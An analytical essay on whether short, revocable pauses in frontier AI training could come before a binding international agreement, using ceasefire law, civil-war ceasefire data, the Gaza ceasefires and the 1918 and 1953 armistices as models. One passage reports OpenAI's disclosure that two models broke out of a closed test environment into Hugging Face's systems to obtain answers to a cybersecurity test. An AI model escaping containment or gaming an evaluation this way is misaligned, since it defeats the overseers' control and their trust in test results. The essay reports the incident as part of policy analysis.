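# Ceasefire, armistice, peace treaty: can pauses in frontier AI training be tried before a binding agreement?

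## What pausing frontier AI training would mean

Frontier AI training produces the most capable AI models of the day, and a pause is a temporary stop to some stated part of that work. Proposals range from one company postponing one training run to a treaty under which every leading developer stops at once. For years, the people asking for a pause were mostly academics and sceptics of the technology. In the summer of 2026, founders and chief scientists of the leading companies began asking for some way to slow down too, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

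A binding international agreement would be the strongest form of pause in frontier AI training, but also the hardest to get, because each party has to trust its rivals to keep it. Governments at war have a similar problem and often make peace in steps: a ceasefire that either side may end, an armistice meant to hold until there is a political settlement, and a peace treaty that legally ends the war. Limits on AI training could perhaps follow the same order, with short pauses that any party may revoke coming before a binding agreement. Whether that makes sense depends a good deal on what exactly would stop.

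### How a company makes a frontier model

The work begins with pretraining. Engineers gather a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions an algorithm nudges the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that the correct tokens become more probable. The usual score is the loss, which is the average surprise per token:

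$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would mean a loss of zero. Perplexity, $e^L$, expresses the loss on another scale. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes out of this one process.

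The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant at this stage. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, so a company that stops only pretraining can keep improving the models it has already pretrained.

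Next, the company's staff and sometimes outsiders evaluate the model. They test what it can do and whether it does what its developers intended, a property researchers call alignment. Testing carries its own risks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

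The last stage is deployment, when people start using the model for real work. Its users include customers and the company's own researchers, and much of the researchers' use goes toward building the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it was not there yet. But AI's role in research already matters to the design of a pause, because stopping training runs doesn't stop the research that AI models now help with.

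### Training compute, and who has it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, did not count as a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

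The world has a lot of hardware that could do this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts global AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At a rough but reasonable $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second per chip, 30,000 H100s, or about 0.15% of the world's stock, could perform $10^{26}$ operations in a little over three months.

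Compute is an attractive basis for a rule because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But methods improve, so the same performance takes less and less compute. The post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance falls: by half about every eight months, about threefold a year, and about fourfold a year. At the threefold rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would take about $3 \times 10^{25}$ next year and $10^{25}$ the year after. If those estimates are roughly right, a fixed compute limit will allow increasingly capable models.

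In the United States, the companies training at or near the frontier are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In China they include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Many Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter article *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six months to a year. If these estimates are right, a company that paused alone for long would lose its place, and the United States could lose its lead if all the American companies paused for a year.

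### Pause, cap and pacing

People use several terms for slowing AI down, and much argument comes from one side attacking a measure the other side did not propose.

A *pause* temporarily stops a specified kind of training. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until at least January while continuing its other research.

A *cap* forbids training above some threshold. It needs no end date, though it may have a condition for raising it. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a cap based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written-out reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then set the next limit.

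Picking the number is awkward because perplexity is an average per token, and Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Each token is then easier to predict, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit than they should be. This could probably be fixed by measuring per word or per character. The gap Kaplan's account points to seems harder to correct for, because a cap on pretraining loss doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

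*Pacing* limits how fast capability may rise while training continues. The clearest example is the waiting period that Amodei wants written into law. When a company finishes a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using that model to improve future ones. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, forecasts that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That figure is the median of a very wide distribution, and it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

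Not everyone distinguishes pacing from pausing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, which a pause or a cap could do. But Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

The differences matter most to whoever has to check compliance. Under a pause, an inspector needs to know whether a forbidden run is happening, while under a cap the inspector also needs to know how large the run is or how good the resulting model is. A waiting period is even harder to check, because the violation is a researcher inside the company using a model for a purpose the rules don't yet allow. A pause is therefore the simplest of the three to write down and, at least in theory, to verify, which is one reason to think of it as a first step.

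### Where matters stood in early December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. The institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges that the call was not heeded.

Three years later, in June 2026, one of the companies, Anthropic, raised the matter itself. Its research arm on AI and society, the Anthropic Institute, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if there were systems to verify that others had really stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

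Favaro and Clark say a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They acknowledge that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. They add that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. One company could pause immediately, but in their view that would mostly change which company leads.

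They did not fill in those three blanks themselves. Scientific American found the company "short on specifics" and quoted a mathematician, Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. Pachocki's cap, five months later, comes closer because it has a trigger (the perplexity limit) and a condition for lifting it (the monitoring milestone). It is not obvious, though, who would decide that the monitors had become good enough.

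In late July, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

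The share of staff who signed varies a lot between labs. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, relays a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The post also includes a complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned of extinction from AI and thought the letter was soft-pedalling. It probably was, and that is probably how it got the signatures. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence about what they would agree to.

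Calls for an actual slowdown came in September. On the 4th, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators behind three AI safety laws urged the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. On the 12th, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He writes that the question about any slowdown was always how to use the extra time, and that the answer now is to study current models, which are good enough to be worth studying. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

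Rivals agreed surprisingly quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised to give outside evaluators access, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei was really arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) noted that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way of slowing down together.

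None of this produced a binding agreement. The closest is the accord that Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves. The United States and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit either country's training, and there is no public sign of a treaty that does.

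The people most in favour of slowing down disagree about pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would resume development, as slowly as the competition allowed.

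Lifland's plan resembles a ceasefire followed by peace talks. Can short, revocable pauses be tried first? If every party kept one for six weeks, would that help predict whether they would keep a binding agreement for ten years?

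## Ceasefires: stops that either side may end

A ceasefire is an agreed or declared stop to fighting that does not legally end the war. Unless the parties add other terms, it commits them only to hold their fire. The causes of the war remain, both armies stay in the field, and both governments may keep recruiting and buying shells. A ceasefire can end because its term runs out, because one side gives notice, or because someone starts shooting and the other side abandons it. If things go well, a more permanent agreement replaces it.

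A ceasefire is a natural model for a first pause in AI training because it covers so little. Rivals who agree on almost nothing can still agree to stop one activity for a while, since neither has to give up its aims or its legal right to start again.

### The Hague articles

The main written rules for suspending a war are in Articles 36 to 41 of the annex to *Hague Convention IV* (1907), a treaty on land warfare.

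Article 36 contains the central rule. The parties suspend military operations by mutual agreement, and if they set no duration, either may resume at any time, provided it warns the enemy within the agreed period. If that period is 72 hours, an army that can get its troops back into defensive positions in that time gives up little safety by keeping the ceasefire, even if it doesn't trust the enemy at all.

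If the parties do set a duration, the article gives neither a right to leave early. A six-week suspension binds both sides for six weeks, though either may refuse to renew it.

Under Article 38 the parties must officially notify their authorities and troops in good time, and fighting stops at once or on a fixed date. Article 39 lets them decide what contact to allow with the inhabitants of the war zone.

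If one party seriously violates the agreement, Article 40 of the Hague rules allows the other to denounce it (give formal notice that it is over) and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting immediately. The article doesn't define "serious" or "urgency" and provides no judge, so the injured party decides for itself. Favaro and Clark wanted any AI pause to specify who adjudicates. The Hague rules work without an adjudicator probably because an army usually knows when it is being attacked, whereas a developer might not know for months that a rival had secretly resumed training.

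Article 41 covers private persons who break the terms on their own initiative. The injured side may demand their punishment and, if necessary, compensation, but it may not treat the ceasefire as broken. If a farmer shoots a sentry, for example, the ceasefire still holds. This keeps individuals from ending a ceasefire, but it also gives a government a motive to blame its own attacks on private persons. The rule would need rewriting for an AI pause between states, because a company that secretly trained a frontier model could count as a private person, and a fine would be a very mild penalty.

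All six articles use the word "armistice", even for a suspension that either side may end at any time. The neat progression from ceasefire to armistice to peace treaty is therefore a later simplification. The terms are still used loosely. After war broke out in Gaza in 2023, the UN Security Council debated whether a resolution should refer to a ceasefire, a truce or a humanitarian pause. In *Ceasefires*, a book of case studies from nine civil wars, Clayton, Mason and colleagues (2025) call that debate political rather than technical, because the diplomats were looking for a word everyone could accept. An agreement's exit terms are a better guide than its title to how firmly it binds the parties. Two armies can agree that either may resume fighting after an hour's warning, whereas a state must give a year's written notice to leave the Hague Convention itself.

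The convention applies only if all the belligerents are states that have joined it, and rebel groups can't join. But most recent research on ceasefires is about civil wars, so the clearest law and the best data cover different kinds of conflict.

### Kinds of ceasefire

A ceasefire is unilateral if one party declares it alone and mutual if two or more parties commit to it. *Bayesian hidden Markov models for latent variable labeling assignments in conflict research* (Williams, Hermansen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each from late 2018. Israel and Hamas agreed to stop fighting in November, and in December Myanmar's army declared a ceasefire towards several ethnic armed groups, which did not reciprocate. *Ceasefires in the Time of COVID-19* (Rustad, Sagård and colleagues, 2020) puts the unilateral share at around a third of all ceasefires. Some parties declare a unilateral ceasefire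 hoping the enemy will follow.

A ceasefire can also be general, covering the whole war, or local, covering certain units within a certain area. When peace talks between Sudan's government and the southern rebels began in June 2002, a local ceasefire already existed in the Nuba Mountains. The parties kept renewing it until they signed a peace agreement in 2005, although fighting went on elsewhere for part of that time. A local ceasefire is attractive as a trial because little is at stake and observers have only one region to watch. A good equivalent in AI is hard to think of, because a company that stops work in one data centre can often run the same job in another.

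Clayton and colleagues also sort ceasefires by content. A *cessation of hostilities* is a temporary commitment to stop fighting, with no monitoring provisions. A *preliminary ceasefire* adds monitoring or verification and always accompanies peace negotiations. A *definitive ceasefire* sets out how the violence will end permanently, usually by disarming one side's fighters or absorbing them into a national army, and is normally part of a peace agreement.

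They also describe partial measures, such as a promise to stop kidnapping politicians or to spare critical infrastructure, but don't count these as ceasefires because the rest of the fighting continues. By that standard, Anthropic's postponement of a pretraining run in November 2026 was not even a unilateral ceasefire, since the company's other research carried on. If every leading company stopped pretraining but continued reinforcement learning, that would also be a partial measure. It might still be useful, but it would be a weak test of whether the companies could stop competing.

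### What 2,202 ceasefires were for, and how long they lasted

For a long time, researchers studying ceasefires had mostly case studies. Govinda Clayton and colleagues then built the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset, which covers civil wars from 1989 to 2020. The dataset includes any arrangement in which at least one party states that it will stop violence, temporarily or permanently, from a specific point in time. The violence doesn't have to stop, so a ceasefire that failed within the hour counts the same as one that held for years.

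*Examining why parties in conflict cease fighting* (2022), a summary of the research, reports 2,202 ceasefires in 109 conflicts across 66 countries. Sudan had the most (169), followed by India (167) and the Philippines (157). Almost every civil war in the period had at least one.

In nearly 70% of ceasefires, the parties cited peaceful resolution of the conflict as a primary motive. About a fifth were short humanitarian stops, for example to deliver relief supplies or recover the dead. Rustad and colleagues, using an earlier version of the data, put the humanitarian share at about a third, so the categories are evidently somewhat imprecise. Other ceasefires only contained a conflict that nobody could settle, as the 2015 Minsk agreement did in Ukraine until Russia's invasion in 2022.

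The 70% figure is somewhat suspect because it relies on what the parties said, and a commander who wants a six-week ceasefire to bring up ammunition will not announce that purpose.

Parties often agree to a ceasefire in the first month of a war, apparently to test whether they are committed to fighting it. If that early attempt fails, the chances of another don't rise again for four years on average. This finding is some evidence that a failed trial pause could make a later one harder to agree, although wars in which an early ceasefire fails may simply be harder to stop. Ceasefires are also more likely after a change of leader, an effect that fades within about a year, and when a mediator's proposal or a religious holiday lets both sides stop without losing face.

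It is much harder to establish how long ceasefires last. The dataset records when each one took effect, but when it stopped mattering is often unclear. Williams and colleagues therefore counted the week a ceasefire began and the next four weeks as the ceasefire period. They were studying whether ceasefires reduce killing at all, a question they call largely unanswered. In Sudan, a ceasefire in early 2003 began a fairly calm period that lasted until the peace agreement. Syria had more than 130 ceasefires, and many seem to have had no effect or were followed by escalation.

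They fit a hidden Markov model to weekly battle deaths in 170 countries from 1989 to 2018. The model treats each country as being in an unobserved state, here a level of conflict intensity, and uses the death counts to estimate how likely the country is to move from one state to another. They left out local ceasefires, renewals, and ceasefires meant to end a war permanently. They were surprised to find that violence tends to escalate in the two weeks *before* a ceasefire.

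There are at least two possible explanations for this. Armies may seize what ground they can before the deadline, or an especially bloody fortnight may push leaders to agree to a ceasefire. The second explanation fits the wider project's finding that ceasefires are more likely when a war is at its bloodiest. If the first is even partly right, announcing a training pause well before it starts would give developers a reason to rush their training runs.

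In *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, Clayton and Sticher studied how the design of written ceasefires from 1990 to 2019 affects how long violence stops. If a single battle death counts as the end, half of the preliminary ceasefires and 30% of the definitive ones ended within three months. Three months without a battle death is a fairly high bar in a civil war, with or without monitors, and the ceasefires last longer if it takes 25 or 100 deaths to end one.

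### Signals, and time to regroup

*Bargaining in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher and Vuković, 2021) points out that some aims parties pursue through ceasefires reduce violence and others fuel it. Its explanation starts from how a leader rates the chances of winning. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021) sets out this explanation at greater length.

As long as leaders expect more from the battlefield than from any deal, they will use a ceasefire to improve their odds. They can rearm, rest tired troops, or wait to attack until the enemy is most vulnerable. They may later learn from the fighting that a settlement would be better than continuing the war, but still hope for better terms. They can then use a ceasefire to show strength, because a leader who can stop every unit on a given day clearly controls the organisation. Building trust and winning public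 support for a settlement become the main purposes of a ceasefire only when further fighting would do leaders more harm than good.

A ceasefire can show whether an armed group's members will obey an order to stop, which its strength in battle doesn't show. According to Clayton and colleagues, many observers saw the Taliban's short ceasefire in February 2020 as evidence that its scattered forces would obey. Senegal's separatist movement, by contrast, split in 1991 into a northern front that complied with a ceasefire and a southern front that ignored it. A short AI pause could similarly show, for example, whether a government can get all its companies to stop at once.

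Holding to a unilateral ceasefire while the other side keeps attacking is a particularly strong sign that a leader is sincere. An insincere leader would have little reason to accept the losses this brings, because a ceasefire only helps a side regroup if the enemy stops too.

Sticher tested the theory on six civil wars in which the parties eventually signed a peace agreement. If leaders go through a stage of wanting a deal but holding out for better terms, fighting should break out at some point after talks begin, even if the talks start under a ceasefire. If they later reach a stage where fighting only does harm, violence should fall just before the agreement, with or without a formal ceasefire.

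| Conflict | From first talks to agreement | When talks began | Just before the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | February 2012 to November 2016 | Fighting | Mutual ceasefire |
| Indonesia (Aceh) | January 2000 to August 2005 | Fighting | Informal mutual stop |
| Nepal | August 2001 to November 2006 | Ceasefire | Mutual ceasefire |
| Philippines (Mindanao) | January 1997 to March 2014 | Fighting | Mutual ceasefire |
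| Senegal (Casamance) | November 2000 to December 2004 | Ceasefire | Informal mutual stop |
| Sudan (north and south) | June 2002 to January 2005 | Local ceasefire | Mutual ceasefire |

Both predictions held in all six cases. The first test is weak, as Sticher acknowledges, because only a ceasefire that lasted throughout the talks would have contradicted the theory. The result also depends on the start date chosen for the talks. If one dates the Philippine talks from a high-level meeting in August 2011 instead of from 1997, the ceasefire never formally broke down. And because the parties signed an agreement in all six wars, we can't use the comparison to estimate how often an early ceasefire fails to lead to one.

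Peace processes can survive many failed ceasefires. The Philippine government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front signed one in 1997, saw it collapse in 2000, 2003 and 2008, and made peace in 2014. Nepal's government and its Maoist rebels saw two ceasefires collapse before their accord. In Colombia, the FARC guerrillas took part in seven ceasefires during the talks in Havana, according to *Conflict violence reduction and pregnancy outcomes*. Five lasted no more than four months, and violence returned soon after they ended. In July 2015 the FARC unilaterally declared another ceasefire, which held until the peace accord. Judging the guerrillas by what followed their short ceasefires would probably have been too pessimistic.

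Some ceasefires are also clearly made in bad faith. Rustad and colleagues report that the Houthis in Yemen made ceasefires with various other groups so that they could reach the capital more easily and overthrow the government. Nobody has a good estimate of how common this is, because a six-week stop looks much the same whether the leader who keeps it wants peace or time to rearm. Sticher notes that if researchers could easily tell what a leader was after, the enemy could too.

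An AI developer could regroup during a pause far more openly than an army could during a ceasefire. Unless the terms of the pause forbade it, the developer could buy chips, collect data and improve its methods without breaking them.

Even a sincere ceasefire removes some of the pressure to settle. Clayton and colleagues report that long-running containment ceasefires have occurred in about a third of separatist conflicts since 1989. In these ceasefires, violence falls to a level that leaders can tolerate, and negotiations stall. Something similar could happen to an AI pause that the parties kept renewing every few months. Such a pause might be much better than an unrestrained race, but it wouldn't bring the parties closer to a treaty.

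### Gaza, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Israel and Hamas agreed on a ceasefire in three phases, after mediation by Egypt, Qatar and the United States. The first phase began on 19 January and was to last 42 days. Hamas would hand over 33 hostages in stages, and Israel would release Palestinian prisoners in agreed numbers, pull its troops back from populated areas and let in more aid. The second phase was supposed to bring a permanent end to the fighting, the release of the remaining living hostages and a full Israeli withdrawal. The parties had not agreed on how to do any of this, and were to start negotiating it by day 16. Reconstruction would come in the third phase.

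The first phase mostly worked. The exchanges went ahead, although each side accused the other of violations and Hamas at one point threatened to stop. Serious negotiations on the second phase never began. Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, had threatened to bring down the government if it didn't return to war after the first phase.

When the 42 days ran out on 1 March, Israel backed an American proposal to extend the first phase in return for the release of more hostages, while Hamas insisted on moving to the second. The next day, Israel stopped aid from entering Gaza. On 18 March it resumed large-scale air strikes, which killed more than 400 people, according to Gaza's health ministry.

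The gap between the phases made the ceasefire possible. Israel would not commit to ending the war while Hamas still held power, and Hamas would not give up its last hostages unless the war ended. Leaving that question for later brought 33 hostages and many prisoners home and gave Gaza several weeks without heavy bombing. But each exchange in the first phase left the two sides with less to trade without settling the main dispute, and by day 42 little remained except the end of the war.

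The agreement did extend the first-phase terms, including the ceasefire, for as long as negotiations on the second phase continued. This was meant to stop the deadline from restarting the war, but it also gave a party that wanted to fight again a reason to block progress in the negotiations. The mediators may not have been able to do better. If they had insisted on agreeing the second phase in January, there would probably have been no ceasefire at all.

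An AI pause with treaty talks scheduled for its third week would have the same weakness. The parties could at least decide beforehand whether the pause continues or lapses if the talks are unfinished at the deadline, and what happens if one party refuses to join them.

The next Gaza ceasefire took effect in October 2025, and Hamas released all the remaining living hostages within days. It has lasted far longer than the one before it. In November 2026 the Board of Peace, which President Trump set up to oversee the plan and heads, sent a progress report to the UN Security Council. The ceasefire has halted major fighting, as Cornwell (2026) reported in *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas for failure to end Gaza war*, but the rest of the plan stalled soon after the start. Hamas was supposed to disarm, Israeli troops to withdraw and reconstruction to begin.

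The shooting has not stopped either. Israel has carried out near-daily strikes, and Hamas fighters have continued to attack Israeli troops, according to The Irish Times' *Trump's Board of Peace accuses Israel and Hamas* (2026). *The Ceaseless Ceasefire* (Southey, 2026) describes life there as perhaps not all-out war but certainly not peace, with no end in sight. Thirteen months into the ceasefire, the board blamed both sides and warned that "a ceasefire that delivers nothing visible cannot be sustained indefinitely".

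## Armistices: stops that hold until a settlement

An armistice is a formal military agreement that stops hostilities, nowadays usually until a political settlement replaces it. A modern armistice remains in force even if talks on a settlement fail, whereas the Gaza ceasefire of January 2025 was to continue past its first 42 days only while the parties kept negotiating.

An armistice would be the middle stage for AI. It would suit parties that have tried a short pause and can't yet agree on a treaty, but don't want to renegotiate the pause every six weeks.

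### How armistices lost their end dates

Armistices used to run for a stated time. Levie (1956), in *The Nature and Scope of the Armistice Agreement*, gives examples of four weeks (Nikolsburg) and 21 days (Shimonoseki). At Malmö in 1848, Prussia and Denmark agreed on seven months, after which the armistice continued automatically unless one of them gave a month's notice. Negotiators of an AI pause could copy this clause, so that the pause would not lapse just because talks were running late, and a party that wanted to leave would have to say so in advance.

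None of the major armistices between 1945 and Levie's article had a fixed term. Israel and Lebanon agreed in 1949 that theirs would last until they reached a peaceful settlement, and the parties in Korea made a similar agreement in 1953.

Lawyers disagree about whether such an agreement ends the war. Levie thought it clearly did not. Fighting stops, but the state of war continues and still governs what the belligerents and neutral countries may do. In 1944, for example, a French journalist named Suarez stood trial for communicating with the enemy during the German occupation. He argued that the Germans had stopped being the enemy when France signed an armistice in June 1940. France's Court of Cassation rejected the argument, and he was executed by firing squad.

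Dinstein takes the opposite view in *The Initiation, Suspension, and Termination of War*, arguing that "armistice" changed its meaning during the twentieth century and that states signing one today give up the right to resume fighting. Their dispute may continue, but on this view any later attack starts a new war. Dinstein's best evidence is probably Italy, which signed an armistice with the Allies in September 1943 and declared war on Germany the next month. If the armistice had only suspended the earlier war, Italy would have been fighting alongside countries with which it was still at war.

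The UN Security Council came close to deciding the question in 1951. Egypt and Israel had signed an armistice in February 1949, but Egypt kept stopping goods bound for Israel in the Suez Canal, claiming a belligerent's right to search ships and seize cargo. In Resolution 95, the Council rejected that claim. It reasoned that the armistice had existed for nearly two and a half years and was "of a permanent character", so neither party could reasonably assert that it was "actively a belligerent". The resolution passed by eight votes to none, with China, India and the Soviet Union abstaining.

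Dinstein reads this as a complete rejection of the idea that the war continued. Levie thought the Council wanted to defuse a dangerous situation and did not intend to change an old rule. The wording is consistent with both readings, since a state can stop being *actively* a belligerent without being at peace. Israel's invasion of Egypt in October 1956 didn't settle the matter, because it was a second war on Dinstein's view and another round of the first on Levie's.

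The two also disagree about Korea. Dinstein calls the claim that the Korean War is still legally in effect "untenable". In *Armistice*, a later, shorter article, Levie argues that either party could end the Korean agreement because it had no fixed term, and reports that North Korea denounced it in 1997. Because specialists can disagree about whether a party may leave an armistice, the parties to an open-ended AI pause should probably state who may withdraw and with how much notice.

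Lawyers also used to argue about what armies may do during an armistice. Some held that an army must not do anything its enemy would have wanted, and been able, to stop if the fighting had continued. Others thought an army could do anything the agreement didn't expressly prohibit. Levie reports that the permissive rule had prevailed by the 1950s, partly because the strict one was hard to enforce and invited accusations. Negotiators responded by listing the prohibited acts in increasing detail.

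Even on Dinstein's reading, an armistice is well short of peace. The former enemies need not trade, exchange ambassadors or open the border, and signing doesn't mean they recognise each other as states. In the 1949 agreements, Israel and its neighbours agreed to stop fighting but reserved all their claims for the final settlement.

### Germany, November 1918

Germany and the Allies signed an armistice at five in the morning on 11 November 1918, and fighting on the Western Front was to stop six hours later. Article 34 of the *Armistice with Germany* (1918) set its length at 36 days, with an option to extend. During that time, one side could repudiate it only if the other failed to carry out a clause, and had to give 48 hours' notice. On paper, it was a short, conditional ceasefire that left both sides free to fight again when it expired on 17 December.

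The disarmament terms made that freedom almost worthless to Germany. Its army had to leave Belgium, France, Luxembourg and Alsace-Lorraine within 15 days and the Rhineland within 31, and Allied garrisons would hold the main Rhine crossings. It also had to hand over 5,000 guns, 25,000 machine guns, 3,000 trench mortars and 1,700 aircraft, half before the tenth day and the rest before the twentieth. Germany had 14 days to surrender its submarines. Ten battleships, six battle cruisers and 50 destroyers were interned, and the Allies kept up their blockade.

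All these deadlines fell within the first 36 days. By the time Germany regained the right to fight, it would have lost much of its equipment and its best defensive line. The armistice was revocable but hardly reversible, since Germany could legally let it lapse but could not get back to where it had stood on 10 November. On the day of the armistice, a reporter in Washington wrote in *Limit of Armistice Period May Extend Over 30-Day Order* that the terms "take from Germany the power to renew" the war.

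The renewals made the position more unequal still. *Armistice Agreements*, a collection of the texts, includes three of them:

- On 13 December the Allies agreed to another month. They complained that Germany had infringed 12 articles, and took the right to occupy more land on the right bank of the Rhine.
- On 16 January they agreed to a further month. In return Germany had to stop building submarines, put its merchant fleet under Allied control and deliver a long list of farm machinery, including 6,500 seed drills.
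- The extension of 16 February had no end date. The Allies could end it at three days' notice, and Germany had no matching right.

In three months, an agreement that either side could let lapse had become one that only the winners could leave. Levie is reluctant to call this an armistice and borrows another writer's term, "capitulatory armistice", for a document in which the victor dictates terms that normally belong in a peace treaty.

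Something similar could happen to an AI pause even if nobody planned it. Suppose two countries stop frontier training for three months, and the weaker one also agrees to ship its best chips to a monitored site in a third country. Both may leave when the three months end, but the weaker country will no longer have its best chips. Short terms also mean frequent renewals, and the stronger country can ask for more at each one. The weaker country's good behaviour would be poor evidence of its intentions, because it might have little choice, just as Germany had very little choice but to keep the peace in the spring of 1919.

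### Korea, July 1953

The Korean armistice is a better model for rivals of roughly equal strength, because neither side had won. The commanders of the American-led United Nations Command, the North Korean army and the Chinese forces signed it on 27 July 1953, and the fighting stopped 12 hours later.

Under *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953), each army pulled back two kilometres from an agreed line, which left a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide. A Military Armistice Commission of five officers from each side was to meet daily and settle violations by negotiation, with no chairman to break a tie.

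The agreement also barred both sides from using the armistice to build up for another war. Under paragraph 13(c), each side could replace its soldiers one for one, up to 35,000 a month, but could not add to them. Paragraph 13(d) set the same one-for-one limit on combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition. Each side could replace a destroyed or worn-out gun only with one of the same type and effectiveness.

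All of these replacements had to come in through ten named ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South. Teams of inspectors from a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission would be stationed there, and ten more teams could investigate complaints elsewhere. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, and the other side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice defined a neutral nation simply as one whose combat troops had not taken part in the war.

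The signatories intended the armistice to last until a political conference settled the conflict. The conference met in Geneva in 1954 and ended without an agreement on Korea.

### How the weapons ban failed

The inspections went badly from the start. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) draws largely on Swedish and Swiss accounts of them. In the North, the teams had to announce inspections two hours ahead and could not see original documents. Their findings always matched the North's own reports exactly. In November 1953 Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, inspected a railway station at Sinuiju with a party of about 30, including interpreters and liaison officers. They found many boxes of apples there and scrap at the next station. A former adviser to the UN Command later wrote of strong evidence that the North was bringing in weapons and aircraft by other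 routes.

At first, inspectors in the South could watch the large UN troop rotations, although Grafström thought the UN Command was notoriously careless with its reports on weapons. From April 1954, they faced restrictions much like those in the North.

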